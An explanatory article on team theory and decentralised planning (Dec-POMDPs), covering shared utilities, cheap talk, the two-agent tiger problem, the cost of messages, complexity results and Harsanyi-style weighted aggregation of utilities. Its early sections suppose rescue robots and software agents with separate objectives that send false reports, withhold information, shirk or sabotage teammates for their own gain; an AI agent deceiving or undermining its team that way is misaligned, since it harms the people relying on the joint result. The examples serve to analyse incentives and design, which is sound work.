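# Shared team utility in decentralised decision-making and its effect on truthfulness

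## Teams, private information and truthful reports

In decentralised decision-making, several agents (people, firms, robots or programs) each choose their own actions, and each sees only part of the situation. One way to coordinate their choices is to give them all a team utility, a single numerical function of outcomes that every member maximises. Economists built a theory of such groups in the 1950s, and AI researchers took it up around 2000 to plan for several robots or software agents at once. Sharing a utility bears on honesty because a member who lies to the others or wrecks their work would seem to spoil its own result too. How far that reasoning holds depends partly on the resources that messages use and on whether the members really share the function.

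### Two robots and a radio

Suppose two rescue robots are in a damaged building. Robot A has searched the east room and robot B the west room. Each room is equally likely to hold one trapped person or three, independently of the other room. Clearing a blocked door takes both robots, and they have time for only one door. Everyone in a room gets out if both robots go to its door, but nobody gets out if the robots go to different doors.

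A utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for better. For the robots, that number is how many people get out. Neither robot knows what is in the other room, so the most it can do is maximise expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls this the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. It also describes four challenges to the theory, including infinite values and aversion to risk, but they matter little in a case this small.

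Each robot's private information is the number of people it has counted in its own room. Without a radio, the robots do best by agreeing on a door in advance, say the east one, which frees two people on average. With a radio, they can share their counts and both go to the door with the higher number, or to the east door if the numbers match. This frees three people in three cases out of four and one person in the fourth, for an average of 2.5.

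Economists call such messages cheap talk, which Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, described as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". Sending a count uses no resources, a robot can announce "east" and drive west, and neither robot has time to check the other's room. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, point out that a message still affects payoffs once somebody acts on it. A listener with wrong information makes a worse choice, and if the speaker has the same preferences about that choice, the speaker loses as well.

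A joint policy gives each agent a rule that maps what it has seen to what it does and says. The policy is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can gain by changing only its own rule. The plan that uses the radio is a Nash equilibrium because it already frees the larger group in every case. But always going east and ignoring the radio is one too, because a robot that goes west alone frees nobody. Farrell and Rabin call this a "babbling" equilibrium and note that every cheap-talk game has one. They find it absurd when the players share a language and have no reason to lie, which seems right, but the definition of a Nash equilibrium doesn't exclude it, so a plan can be an equilibrium without being a good plan.

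### What makes a group a team

The robots are a team in the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner's sense of the word. Radner (2018) defines a team as decision-makers "with common interests and beliefs" who control different decisions and may base them on different information. Arrow (1991), in a memoir of Marschak, the theory's founder, specifies that the members share *prior* beliefs, the probabilities they start with. The robots are therefore still a team when their beliefs differ because A has looked into the east room and B has not.

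Two robots with the same utility function can still rank the same two plans in opposite orders if their beliefs differ. Suppose both want as many people out as possible, but A's software estimates a one in ten chance that the east roof collapses and B's estimates one in two. Radner's definition of a team excludes this case through its condition on beliefs.

A team's problem is therefore one of information. Arrow (1982), in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, works through an example in which managers exchange no messages. Each manager controls one resource and alone knows how much of it there is. A joint product needs one unit of every resource per unit of output, so the smallest contribution sets the output. Whatever a manager keeps back goes into a specialised use worth a fixed amount per unit. Added up across the resources, these amounts are less than the value of one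 unit of the joint product. If the managers knew all the quantities, each would contribute an amount equal to the supply of the scarcest resource. Since they don't, each has to guess how large a contribution the others will match.

Arrow shows that the best rules have a simple form: contribute everything up to a common ceiling, c, and keep back the rest. For two resources the ceiling solves

P₁(c) × P₂(c) = w₁P₁(c) + w₂P₂(c)

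where P₁(c) is the probability that the first manager has more than c, and w₁ is the value of a unit of the first resource in its specialised use. The left side is the chance that both managers could go beyond the ceiling, and so that a slightly higher one would yield more of the joint product. The right side is what the higher ceiling would take, on average, from the specialised uses. Say each supply is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and one unit, and each specialised use is worth a quarter. Then (1 − c)² = ½(1 − c), and the ceiling is half a unit. Under this rule the joint product adds about 0.104 to what the managers would get from specialised use alone, against 0.167 if they knew each other's supplies. The difference, about 0.06, is the most that a full exchange of reports could be worth to this team. If the exchange costs more than that, the team does better without it,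 and nobody has been dishonest.

Suppose the robots now have separate objectives, meaning they maximise different functions, so what helps one may harm the other. Robot B's utility still counts everyone who gets out. Robot A's owner has a contract for the east room only, so A's utility counts only the people freed from there. A has found one person, and B believes A's message.

| A's report, when the true count is one | West room holds one | West room holds three | Average number freed | Average number freed from the east room |
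|---|---|---|---|---|
| "One" (true) | both go east, one freed | both go west, three freed | 2 | 0.5 |
| "Three" (false) | both go east, one freed | both go east, one freed | 1 | 1 |

The false report halves the number of people rescued but doubles robot A's own result. Under the team utility, sending it would have been a mistake for A.

Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, found the same pattern in large firms. The head office of a conglomerate makes a decision that affects every division, based partly on the division managers' reports. A manager who cares about one division's profit may do better by reporting falsely, even though honest reports would maximise the firm's total profit. In a team in Marschak and Radner's sense, Groves writes, "there is no incentive problem since there is no conflict of interest". Employees in general may not share the head's preferences, and team theory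 doesn't imply that they do.

Cheap talk has no value when one side's gain is the other's loss. Wolitzky (2024) states in the lecture slides *Cheap Talk* that every equilibrium of such a game gives both sides the same payoffs as babbling. If sender and receiver have identical interests, an equilibrium exists in which the sender reveals everything. Most real groups fall between these extremes, and their members may convey some information even though they disagree about what to do with it.

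### False reports, withholding, shirking and sabotage

"Dishonesty" runs together at least four kinds of conduct, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

A false report is a message that misstates the sender's private information, like A's "three" above. An agent is truthful if it reports its private information accurately.

A can withhold information by sending nothing, or by sending "people here" without a number. Farrell and Rabin give an example in which withholding benefits the sender. Sally knows which of two tasks needs doing. An employer, Rayco, can hire her for the first task, for the second, or as a manager who picks the task herself. If Rayco hires her for the right task, she gets 2 and Rayco gets 5. If it hires her for the wrong one, she gets 1 and Rayco gets −2. If it makes her manager, each gets 3. If Sally reveals what she knows, Rayco hires her for the right task.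 If she refuses, and Rayco thinks the two tasks equally likely, it expects only 1.5 on average from choosing a task itself, so it makes her manager. Sally then gets 3 instead of 2 without saying anything false, and Rayco gets 3 instead of 5.

An agent shirks when it accepts its part of the plan and then does less than the plan requires, as when A arrives at the right door but pushes at half power to spare its battery. *Marginal Productivity Analysis in Teams* takes up Alchian and Demsetz's 1972 argument that when people produce something together, finding out what each one added may cost so much that the employer measures effort instead. (In that argument, a "team" is any group with a joint output, whatever its members want, which is a looser definition than Marschak's.) Computer networks have a version of the problem. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Self-Stabilization with Selfish Agents*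 (2021) describes sensors with the common goal of organising themselves into clusters. Some sensors also have goals of their own that give them a reason to skip certain rules. If they do, the network can settle into an arrangement that doesn't meet the common goal, with only the skipped rules left to run.

Sabotage is action that makes the team's result worse, such as jamming the right door, or driving to the wrong one so that the other robot waits in vain.

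This behaviour is malicious if the agent gains when the team does worse, rather than merely self-interested, where the agent ignores the team's result and pursues its own. *Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games* (2008) formalises this distinction for agents that share congested routes, with malicious agents choosing so as to maximise the average delay of the selfish ones. *Byzantine Game Theory* (2025) describes malicious agents more broadly as those that derive utility from the system's poor performance or from other agents' losses. It also cites the price of malice, a measure of how much worse a group of self-interested agents does once malicious agents join it.

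By this test, sabotage for its own sake is malicious, while shirking is normally self-interested, since the robot that spares its battery loses nothing if the rescue succeeds anyway. False reports and withholding can be either. A's false "three" was self-interested because A wanted B's help at the east door and gained nothing from leaving people behind in the west. The same message from a robot whose utility fell with each rescue would be malicious. Even deliberate damage can be self-interested, as when the selfish sensors disturb a network that has already reached its goal because they prefer different settings for themselves. The other sensors may not be able to tell self-interest from malice, but the difference should matter to a designer, because a payment large enough to make cooperation worthwhile can persuade a self-interested agent but will be wasted on one whose main gain is the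 harm.

Researchers in distributed computing classify agents differently. In *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* (2024), Byzantine agents deviate from the protocol in arbitrary ways, altruistic agents always follow it, and rational agents deviate when doing so benefits them. The term "Byzantine" covers faulty machines as well as malicious ones. A team member doesn't quite fit any of the three types. It maximises a utility, as a rational agent does, but the utility is the team's, and unlike an altruistic agent it would deviate from the protocol whenever that helped the team.

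### From economics to AI planning

Marschak ran the Cowles Commission, an economics research group at the University of Chicago, from 1943 to 1948, then turned to more abstract work. By Arrow's account, studying the value of information led him to ask how limits on communication affect an organisation, and he arrived at the theory of teams as a simplification of game theory. Earlier economists had justified decentralisation on the grounds that moving information takes resources, but had then looked for procedures that reached the same allocation as if it took none. Marschak included the scarcity of communication in the problem itself.

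In *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, Marschak (1955) treats the absence of conflict as a starting point. He says the scientific study of organisations is a big task that must proceed step by step, and that the team is a particularly simple form to begin with. Radner and Marschak's *Team Decision Problems* (1955), a long discussion paper, reached a journal in 1962. A chapter of their book *Economic Theory of Teams* was circulating by October 1958, but the book did not come out until 1972. Control engineers also took an interest in teams. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* recounts Radner's earlier result that, if the uncertainty is normally distributed and the cost is quadratic, there is an optimal set of decision rules that are linear in what each member observes. Tsitsiklis and Athans later proved that the general problem is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm solves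 every case unless P equals NP.

Earlier team problems mostly involved a single round of decisions. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2000) introduced the Dec-POMDP, a planning model in which several agents act over a series of steps, each on its own observations, for one joint reward. One motivating example was two robots that push a box together and lose pushing time whenever they stop to communicate.

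Two years later, Pynadath and Tambe's *Multiagent Teamwork* drew explicitly on economics. It extended Marschak and Radner's model of a team to cover actions over time and communication, which may itself reduce the team's utility. AI researchers already had a richer concept of teamwork. Cohen and Levesque's *Teamwork* (1991) had contrasted drivers in ordinary traffic, who coordinate through signs and rules, with drivers who decide to travel as a convoy and so act more like a single agent with its own intentions. Theories in that tradition required team members to make joint commitments and ensure that each knew what the others believed. Pynadath and Tambe dropped these requirements from the definition and treated them as methods that might or might not benefit a team on balance. They kept only the assumption that a group of "selfless agents" has a joint utility function, so that each member's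 preferences are exactly the team's.

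## How one joint reward drives decentralised planning

Team members whose preferences are exactly the team's don't need persuading, but someone still has to work out what each of them should do. The decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP) makes this a well-defined mathematical problem. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and actions.

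*Taming Decentralized POMDPs* (Nair, Tambe and colleagues, 2003) introduced a small example that researchers still use to test planning methods. Two agents stand in a corridor with two doors. Behind one door is a tiger, and behind the other is treasure. At each step, each agent can open a door or listen for the tiger.

### The elements of the model

| Element | Symbol | In the tiger problem |
|---|---|---|
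| Agents | 1, …, n | A and B |
| States | S | tiger left or tiger right, equally likely at the start |
| Actions | Aᵢ for agent i | listen, open left, open right |
| Transitions | T(s, a, s′) | the tiger stays put while both agents listen; once anyone opens a door, it is equally likely to be behind either |
| Observations | Oᵢ for agent i, with probabilities O(a, s′, o) | a sound from the left or the right, correct 85% of the time if both agents listened and random otherwise |
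| Reward | R(s, a) | one number for the pair |
| Horizon | h | the number of steps |

The joint action a contains one action for each agent, and the joint observation o contains one observation for each. T is the probability that state s and joint action a lead to state s′. O is the probability that the agents then observe o. In the tiger problem the two agents' errors are independent, so A may hear the tiger on the left while B hears it on the right.

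The joint reward R makes the model cooperative. It depends on the state and on everyone's actions, and all the agents receive the same number. The model takes R as given, however its designer weighed the members' interests against each other. For the tiger problem, Nair and colleagues chose these values:

| What the agents do | Joint reward |
|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the treasure's door | +20 |
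| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the treasure's door, the other listens | +9 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | −101 |

An agent that opens a door alone risks losing 101 to gain 9, while two agents that open the same door together risk losing 50 to gain 20. Opening the same door together is much better, but neither agent knows what the other has heard.

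### Policies, histories and value

A single agent with imperfect sensors can summarise everything it has observed in a belief, a probability for each state, and choose its action from that. An agent in a team can't do this from its own observations alone. Suppose A has listened twice and heard the tiger on the left both times. The probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.97 if B was listening too. It is 0.85 if B opened a door at the first step, because the tiger may have moved and A's first sound was random, and 0.5 if B opened one at the second step. A doesn't know what B did, so it can't form a belief about the tiger without knowing how B chooses, and B's choices depend on sounds that A never heard.

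For this reason, a policy in a Dec-POMDP maps an agent's whole history of observations to an action (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, 2008, *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*). If the policy is deterministic, the agent's past actions follow from its observations, so the history needn't include them. A joint policy π contains one such policy for each agent. Usually a single planner computes all the policies in advance and distributes them to the agents. While acting, the agents then know each other's policies but not each other's observations.

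The value of a joint policy is its expected total reward:

V(π) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(sₕ₋₁, aₕ₋₁)]

This is the team utility. To calculate it, the planner works backwards from the last step. Let H stand for the histories of all the agents together, and a for the joint action that π prescribes after H. Then

V(s, H) = R(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) × O(a, s′, o) × V(s′, H followed by o)

where the sum runs over every possible next state s′ and joint observation o, and V is zero once the horizon is over. Averaging V over the starting states, with empty histories, gives V(π). No agent could do this sum while acting, since it involves everyone's histories at once.

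The agents don't observe R while they act either. The planner needs R to compare policies, but seeing it at run time would give the agents extra information. For example, an agent that opened the right-hand door and received +9 instead of +20 would know that its partner had been listening. Oliehoek and colleagues want the observations to include everything the agents can learn from, so a designer whose robots can see the reward should add it to their observations.

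### Two steps in the corridor

With a horizon of two and no messages, the agents do best to listen twice and never open a door. Opening a door at the first step is a blind guess, with an expected reward of ½ × 20 − ½ × 50 = −15 even if both agents choose the same door. So they listen, for a reward of −2, and each hears one sound. Both sounds are correct with probability 0.85² = 0.7225, both are wrong with probability 0.15² = 0.0225, and they differ with probability 0.255. The main options at the second step are as follows.

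| Second step, after both have listened | Expected reward at that step | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Both listen again | −2 | −4 |
| A opens right if it heard "left", and otherwise listens; B listens | ½ × (0.85 × 9 − 0.15 × 101) − ½ × 2 = −4.75 | −6.75 |
| A opens the door opposite its sound; B listens | 0.85 × 9 − 0.15 × 101 = −7.5 | −9.5 |
| Each opens the door opposite its own sound | 0.7225 × 20 − 0.0225 × 50 − 0.255 × 100 = −12.175 | −14.175 |
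| Both open a door agreed in advance | ½ × 20 − ½ × 50 = −15 | −17 |

Every other rule that opens a door also scores below −4. If each agent trusts the sound it hears, both find the treasure nearly three times out of four, but they open different doors in a quarter of cases, and those penalties outweigh the total reward from the treasure.

Now let the agents tell each other what they heard after the first listen, free of charge and truthfully. If the sounds match, both open the opposite door. If the sounds differ, they are back to even odds, and both listen again. The total is

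−2 + 0.7225 × 20 − 0.0225 × 50 − 0.255 × 2 = 10.815

so the exchange of two words is worth almost 15 points. The agents' hearing is no better than before, but they now know when they agree.

Extra time to listen can replace some communication. With three steps and no messages, each agent can listen twice and open a door only if the two sounds it hears match. This plan yields an average joint reward of 5.19, because two matching sounds make an agent fairly sure where the tiger is and what its partner will do.

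### One reward for each agent

Replace R(s, a) with a separate function Rᵢ(s, a) for each agent, leave everything else alone, and the Dec-POMDP becomes a partially observable stochastic game. The lecture slides *DEC POMDP* define the two models side by side and describe the Dec-POMDP as the cooperative version of the game. Each joint policy now has n values, one for each agent:

Vᵢ(π) = E[Rᵢ(s₀, a₀) + … + Rᵢ(sₕ₋₁, aₕ₋₁)]

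In a Dec-POMDP, V ranks all joint policies. With finitely many actions, observations and steps, there are finitely many deterministic joint policies, so at least one of them is the best. In the game, a policy that is best for one agent may be poor for another. Suppose the rescue robots have separate objectives, with one person in the east room and three in the west. Going west together gives A 0 and B 3, and going east together gives each of them 1. "The optimal joint policy" has no meaning until someone specifies for whom it is optimal. Adding the two rewards would restore a ranking, but only by deciding how much each robot counts.

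Game theorists look for equilibria instead, but these often don't determine which plan to choose. For example, both of the robots' plans are Nash equilibria. According to the textbook chapter *Collaborative Agents*, a practical reason to use Dec-POMDPs where they fit is that approximate methods can optimise one shared objective more easily than they can find an equilibrium among several objectives.

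In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, so a planner can measure how badly a policy could go wrong. *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* (2025) tests its methods on competitive and adversarial versions of the tiger problem and reports each policy's exploitability, which is how much an opponent could gain by playing the best reply to it. A team doesn't need this measure because its members share one reward, so none of them gains from another's mistakes.

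### What a message is worth

The basic Dec-POMDP has no separate channel for talking. Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, added one and called the result a COM-MTDP. Each step now has two phases. The agents first observe and send messages; then they take in what the others sent and act. The joint reward has two parts,

R(s, a, σ) = R_A(s, a) + R_Σ(s, σ)

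where σ is the set of messages sent. The second part is never positive, so a message can cost the team something but has no value in itself. Whatever it is worth comes from the better actions that follow.

If messages are free, no communication policy does better than one in which every agent reports everything it observes, provided that the agents then use the reports as well as possible. Pynadath and Tambe proved this, including for policies in which agents stay silent or lie. Teammates who have all the observations can work out what messages they would have received under any other policy and act as they would have then, so the extra information can't make the team do worse.

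When sending a message reduces the team's reward, the team has to weigh that loss against what the message adds. In the two-step tiger problem, suppose only A reports its sound and both agents act on it. They open the right door with probability 0.85, for a total of −2 + 0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 50 = 7.5. The first report therefore raises the total by 11.5 points, from −4 to 7.5, and the second adds only 3.315 more. If each report deducts 5 points, the team gets 2.5 if one agent reports, 0.815 if both do and −4 if neither does, so only one agent should report. If each report deducts more than 11.5 points, neither should.

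The team can also convey the same information with fewer messages if the agents agree to transmit only after hearing "left", so that silence means "right". Each agent then sends a message only half the time. If each message deducts 5 from the team's reward, having both agents report deducts 5 on average and leaves the team with 5.815, compared with 5 when only one agent reports under the same code. This works because messages in a COM-MTDP arrive instantly and without error, whereas silence on a real radio might also mean a flat battery.

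Pynadath and Tambe turned the comparison between a message's worth and its price into a general test. In their setting, one agent learns that the team has reached a joint goal, and it can either announce this or say nothing. It should make the announcement if

E[future reward if it announces] − E[future reward if it stays silent] ≥ 0

with the price of the message included in the first term. Their example is a pair of helicopters crossing enemy territory. An armed escort flies ahead and destroys a radar station whose position nobody knew beforehand. The transport behind it flies low, at half speed, until it learns that the radar is gone. Say it has six units of distance left when that happens. At full speed it arrives in six steps instead of twelve, and the team earns a fixed reward for every step it spends at the destination. If there is a 30% chance that the transport saw the explosion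 itself, the message saves 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 steps on average, and the escort should send it if it costs less than 4.2 steps' reward.

Earlier systems used simpler rules. Jennings's rule had agents announce every joint goal as soon as they believed the team had reached it. In STEAM, an agent multiplied the probability that teammates would miss the news by a fixed penalty for miscoordination, and sent the message if the product exceeded the penalty for sending it. Pynadath and Tambe showed that STEAM's rule is a crude approximation of the exact test and leads to needless messages in a significant range of settings. But the exact test requires summing over all possible future sequences of states and observations, which takes too long for most real problems, so a crude rule may still be the sensible choice.

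### Why a common interest leaves planning hard

In the tiger problem with two steps, an agent's rule has to cover three situations: the start, and one for each sound it may hear. With three actions there are 3³ = 27 such rules, and 27² = 729 joint policies. A third step brings the number of situations to seven and the number of joint policies to 4,782,969. With a fourth there are about 200 trillion. In general, an agent with |A| actions and |O| possible observations has

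|A| to the power (|O|ʰ − 1) / (|O| − 1)

rules to choose from. The horizon sits in an exponent of an exponent.

Bernstein and colleagues proved that no method can find the best joint policy efficiently in every case. Deciding whether some joint policy is worth at least K is NEXP-complete, even for two agents, when the horizon is shorter than the number of states. NEXP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and a complete problem is as hard as any in its class. *Collaborative Agents* points out that NEXP has been proved not to be contained in P, the class of problems with polynomial-time algorithms. So no polynomial-time algorithm can solve all Dec-POMDPs, whether or not P equals NP. Finding a nearly optimal policy is equally hard in general, as Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026) note in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration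 with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*.

Pynadath and Tambe worked out how the difficulty depends on what the agents can see and on whether talking is free:

| | Each agent sees the state | Pooled observations reveal the state | Pooled observations leave doubt | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages, or messages at a price | P | NEXP | NEXP | NP |
| Free messages | P | P | PSPACE | NP |

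Each entry is the class for which the planning problem is complete. NP contains problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and PSPACE contains those it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE is also the class for a single agent with imperfect sensors, because a team that can share everything without penalty behaves like one agent that receives every member's observations and chooses every member's actions. The planner can therefore use single-agent methods for such a team.

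The members have identical interests in every cell of this table. The problem's complexity rises to NEXP because each agent has to act on information the others lack. With a common utility, the planner doesn't have to account for bargaining or betrayal, but all the combinations of private histories remain. Pynadath and Tambe conclude that devoting resources to communication can both improve decisions and make the planning problem much simpler.

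According to *Collaborative Agents*, the planning problem drops to the complexity class P if no agent can affect another's part of the state or what another observes, and the reward is a sum of separate parts. Such agents barely need a joint plan, though.

### How planners cope

Nair and colleagues developed Joint Equilibrium-based Search for Policies (JESP), which does not guarantee an optimal joint policy. It starts from a random joint policy and finds the best policy for one agent at a time, holding the others fixed, until no change to a single agent's policy helps. The team's value never falls during the search. On a 2 GHz computer, a version that tried every policy took more than five minutes to plan three steps of the tiger problem, while a version that built policies up step by step planned seven steps in 30 seconds.

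JESP stops at a Nash equilibrium, which may be a bad one. Sinha and colleagues illustrate this with two agents who each choose between actions a and b. The joint reward is 2 if both choose a, 6 if both choose b and −10 if they differ. Suppose both start out choosing a 90% of the time. The first agent's expected reward is then 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8 for a and 0.1 × 6 − 0.9 × 10 = −8.4 for b. Both agents therefore settle on a, and the team stays at a reward of 2.

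Their remedy is to make the planner temporarily optimistic. Instead of the expected reward X, it maximises

(1/λ) × log E[e^(λX)]

which gives extra weight to high rewards when λ is positive. With λ = 1, action a scores about 1.9 and b about 3.7, so the first agent switches to b and the second follows. The planner then lowers λ to zero, so that by the end it is maximising the ordinary expected reward again. It also changes each rule gradually, mixing the new one with the old.

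The method is meant for agents with little memory, which keep one of a few memory states instead of a full history. On the tiger problem with 100 steps, agents with two memory states each earned 120.3 and agents with four earned 152.0, against about 170.9 for the best methods that use longer histories. Without optimism or gradual change, the same procedure ended at −200, the total reward for listening at every step. In a much larger benchmark, in which two agents push boxes, agents with no memory earned 2,229 and agents with four memory states earned 2,421. Sinha and colleagues take this to mean that a problem's difficulty depends on how much the agents need to remember, as well as on its size. Their comparison also suggests that the tiger problem is harder than its small size implies.

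*Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) exploits the structure of problems in which each action's effect is certain. Planning is still difficult in these problems because the agents may start in any of many states and so may see many different sequences of observations. The method therefore avoids reasoning over joint histories and uses a faster variant of JESP, which again finds Nash equilibria.

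For large teams, Karabulut and Braun (2026), in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, use the fact that some agents are interchangeable. If eight of twelve identical agents take one action and four take another, it doesn't matter which eight, so a single count replaces 495 assignments. They apply the same idea to policies. With two actions, two observations and two decisions to make, each agent has eight possible rules, and twelve agents have about 69 billion joint policies. Counting only how many agents follow each rule leaves 50,388. Planning time then grows polynomially with the number of agents if the horizon and the numbers of actions, observations and groups of interchangeable agents are fixed. The method doesn't make long horizons any easier, and with only two agents, as in the tiger problem, the counting takes more work than it saves.

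Engineers have begun to use the model for maintenance, with one agent for each component of a structure and the total cost as the joint reward. In *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026) trained such agents on systems of four deteriorating components. These systems were small enough to compute a near-optimal central plan for comparison. When the system needed all four components to work, the agents' policies were on average 0.3% worse than the central plan. When it needed only one, they were on average 10.3% worse, and those from the best learning algorithm were 6.3% worse.

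A likely reason is that every worn part in the first system needs repair whatever the other agents do, while agents in the second must avoid all making repairs at once or all leaving them to each other. The central controller also sees every inspection result, so some of the loss may come from missing information rather than poor learning. Even so, the trained agents beat the best fixed maintenance rules that Bhustali and colleagues could tune.

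## Building the team utility as a weighted sum

A Dec-POMDP planner takes the joint reward as given. If the agents, or the people they work for, start out with utilities of their own, someone first has to combine them. The usual way is to add them up:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Here W is the team utility, wᵢ is a non-negative weight, and uᵢ is agent i's individual utility, which ranks outcomes for that agent alone.

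For the rescue robots with separate objectives, going east was worth 1 to each robot, and going west was worth 0 to A and 3 to B. If the weights add up to one, the team utility is 1 for going east and three times B's weight for going west. The team should therefore go west if B's weight is above a third.

The weighted sum makes three assumptions. First, the size of the differences between an agent's utilities must be meaningful, because a ranking of outcomes alone has no quantities to add. Second, a gain for one agent can offset a loss to another at a fixed rate, however badly off the loser already is. Third, only the members' utilities count, so a fair procedure has value only if some member's utility includes it.

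If the joint reward at each step is a weighted sum of the agents' separate rewards, then the value of a joint policy is the same weighted sum of its values to the agents, because expectation is linear. The planner can then use any Dec-POMDP method unchanged.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi derived the weighted sum from three premises: each member's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, the group's preferences satisfy them too, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. The third premise is called Pareto indifference. *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (d'Aspremont and Mongin, 2008) states the conclusion as a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant, which doesn't affect how the group ranks its options.

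Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the proof with fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so each has a utility of 1 for a banana and 0 for a coconut. The group's utility is 1 if both get bananas and 0 if both get coconuts. Say Ann's utility for an apple is 0.8, which means that she would swap an apple for an 80% chance of a banana and a 20% chance of a coconut. Bob's utility for a strawberry is 0.5. Now compare two coin tosses:

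| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Together | Ann gets an apple, Bob a strawberry | both get coconuts |
| Apart | Ann gets an apple, Bob a coconut | Ann gets a coconut, Bob a strawberry |

Ann has an even chance of an apple in both rows, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry. Both are indifferent, so the group must be indifferent as well. Because the group maximises expected utility,

½W(apple, strawberry) + ½ × 0 = ½W(apple, coconut) + ½W(coconut, strawberry)

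and doubling both sides splits the value of the pair into a part for Ann and a part for Bob. If Bob gets a coconut anyway, Ann's apple is as good for the group as an 80% chance of her banana. So Ann's part is 0.8 × W(banana, coconut), and Bob's part is 0.5 × W(coconut, banana) by the same reasoning. The two remaining W's are the weights. If they are 0.6 and 0.4, the apple and the strawberry together are worth 0.48 + 0.20 = 0.68 to the group.

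Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, as *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes, and later authors supplied other proofs. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that if a group nearly satisfies the Pareto condition, its utility is close to a weighted sum.

Pareto indifference alone allows negative weights. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) adopts it for that reason, because if everyone is indifferent except a sociopath, the group may want the opposite of what the sociopath wants. A designer could likewise give a known malicious agent a negative weight. To make every weight positive, d'Aspremont and Mongin use a stronger condition, under which the group prefers one option to another if some member does and no member prefers the reverse.

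### What the weights do, and where they come from

The main objection to using the theorem for design is that it doesn't determine the weights. In the fruit example, the weights came from the group's view of giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut, but a designer who is still constructing the group's preferences has no such view. Three plans for two agents show that the choice of weights matters. Each pair lists the plan's utility to agent 1 and then to agent 2.

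| Plan | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Weights 0.8 and 0.2, agent 2's utility × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 5 | **8** | 8 |
| (6, 6) | **6** | 6 | 16.8 |
| (0, 10) | 5 | 2 | **20** |

The compromise has the highest team utility under equal weights, and agent 1's best plan has the highest under weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Multiplying agent 2's utility by ten then changes the choice to agent 2's best plan. Agent 2's preferences are the same as before, because expected utility theory does not fix the unit or the zero point of a utility function. The effect of a weight therefore depends on the unit of the utility it multiplies. In the original units, the compromise wins whenever agent 1's weight is between 0.4 and 0.6. After the change, it wins only between about 0.87 and 0.94.

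Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, accepts that Harsanyi established at most a weighted sum of well-being, since individual preferences provide no standard for comparing one person's units with another's. That standard has to come from elsewhere, and the decision analyst Ralph Keeney makes the comparison an explicit step in constructing a group utility and discusses who should make it. D'Aspremont and Mongin add an anonymity condition, under which the group is indifferent to exchanging its members' utilities. This makes the weights equal, but only if the utilities are already in comparable units.

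Another answer is to rescale each member's utility so that its worst outcome scores 0 and its best scores 1, and then add without weights. The economists Karni and Weymark call this relative utilitarianism and derive it from Harsanyi's axioms plus a condition of impartiality. It solves the problem of units, since multiplying a utility by ten no longer affects the result. However, the result can depend on options that nobody would choose. With the three plans above, the rescaled totals are 1, 1.2 and 1, so the team chooses the compromise. Now add a plan worth −30 to agent 1 and nothing to agent 2. Agent 1's scale must now include −30, so the rescaled differences among its other outcomes shrink. The totals become 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and the team switches to agent 2's favourite plan.

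A designer can avoid this by fixing the range in advance, but choosing the range is another judgement about how much each member counts. If members supply their own utilities, they may also have a reason to misstate them.

### Everyone has to use the same weights

Suppose both agents care about each other, but each cares more about itself. Each gives its own utility a weight of 0.8 and the other's a weight of 0.2. Agent 1 then scores the three plans 8, 6 and 2, while agent 2 scores them 2, 6 and 8. Both functions are weighted sums of the same two utilities, but the agents rank the plans in opposite orders. Because they have separate objectives, agent 1 could gain from a false report that led agent 2 to help with (10, 0).

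A smaller bias may go unnoticed at first. If each agent puts a weight of 0.55 on its own utility and 0.45 on the other's, both still rank the compromise first. But if the compromise turns out to be impossible, agent 1 prefers (10, 0) and agent 2 prefers (0, 10). The agents' weights need to match only in proportion, since weights of 1 and 1 rank plans the same way as weights of 2 and 2.

Team members can also disagree when they all receive the same reward. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, consider vector rewards, with one number for each objective. In one of their examples, some friends choose a holiday, and each has a software agent to decide on their behalf. The friends will all get the same holiday and agree that cost, distance to the beach, hours of sun and nearby museums matter, but they differ on how much each matters.

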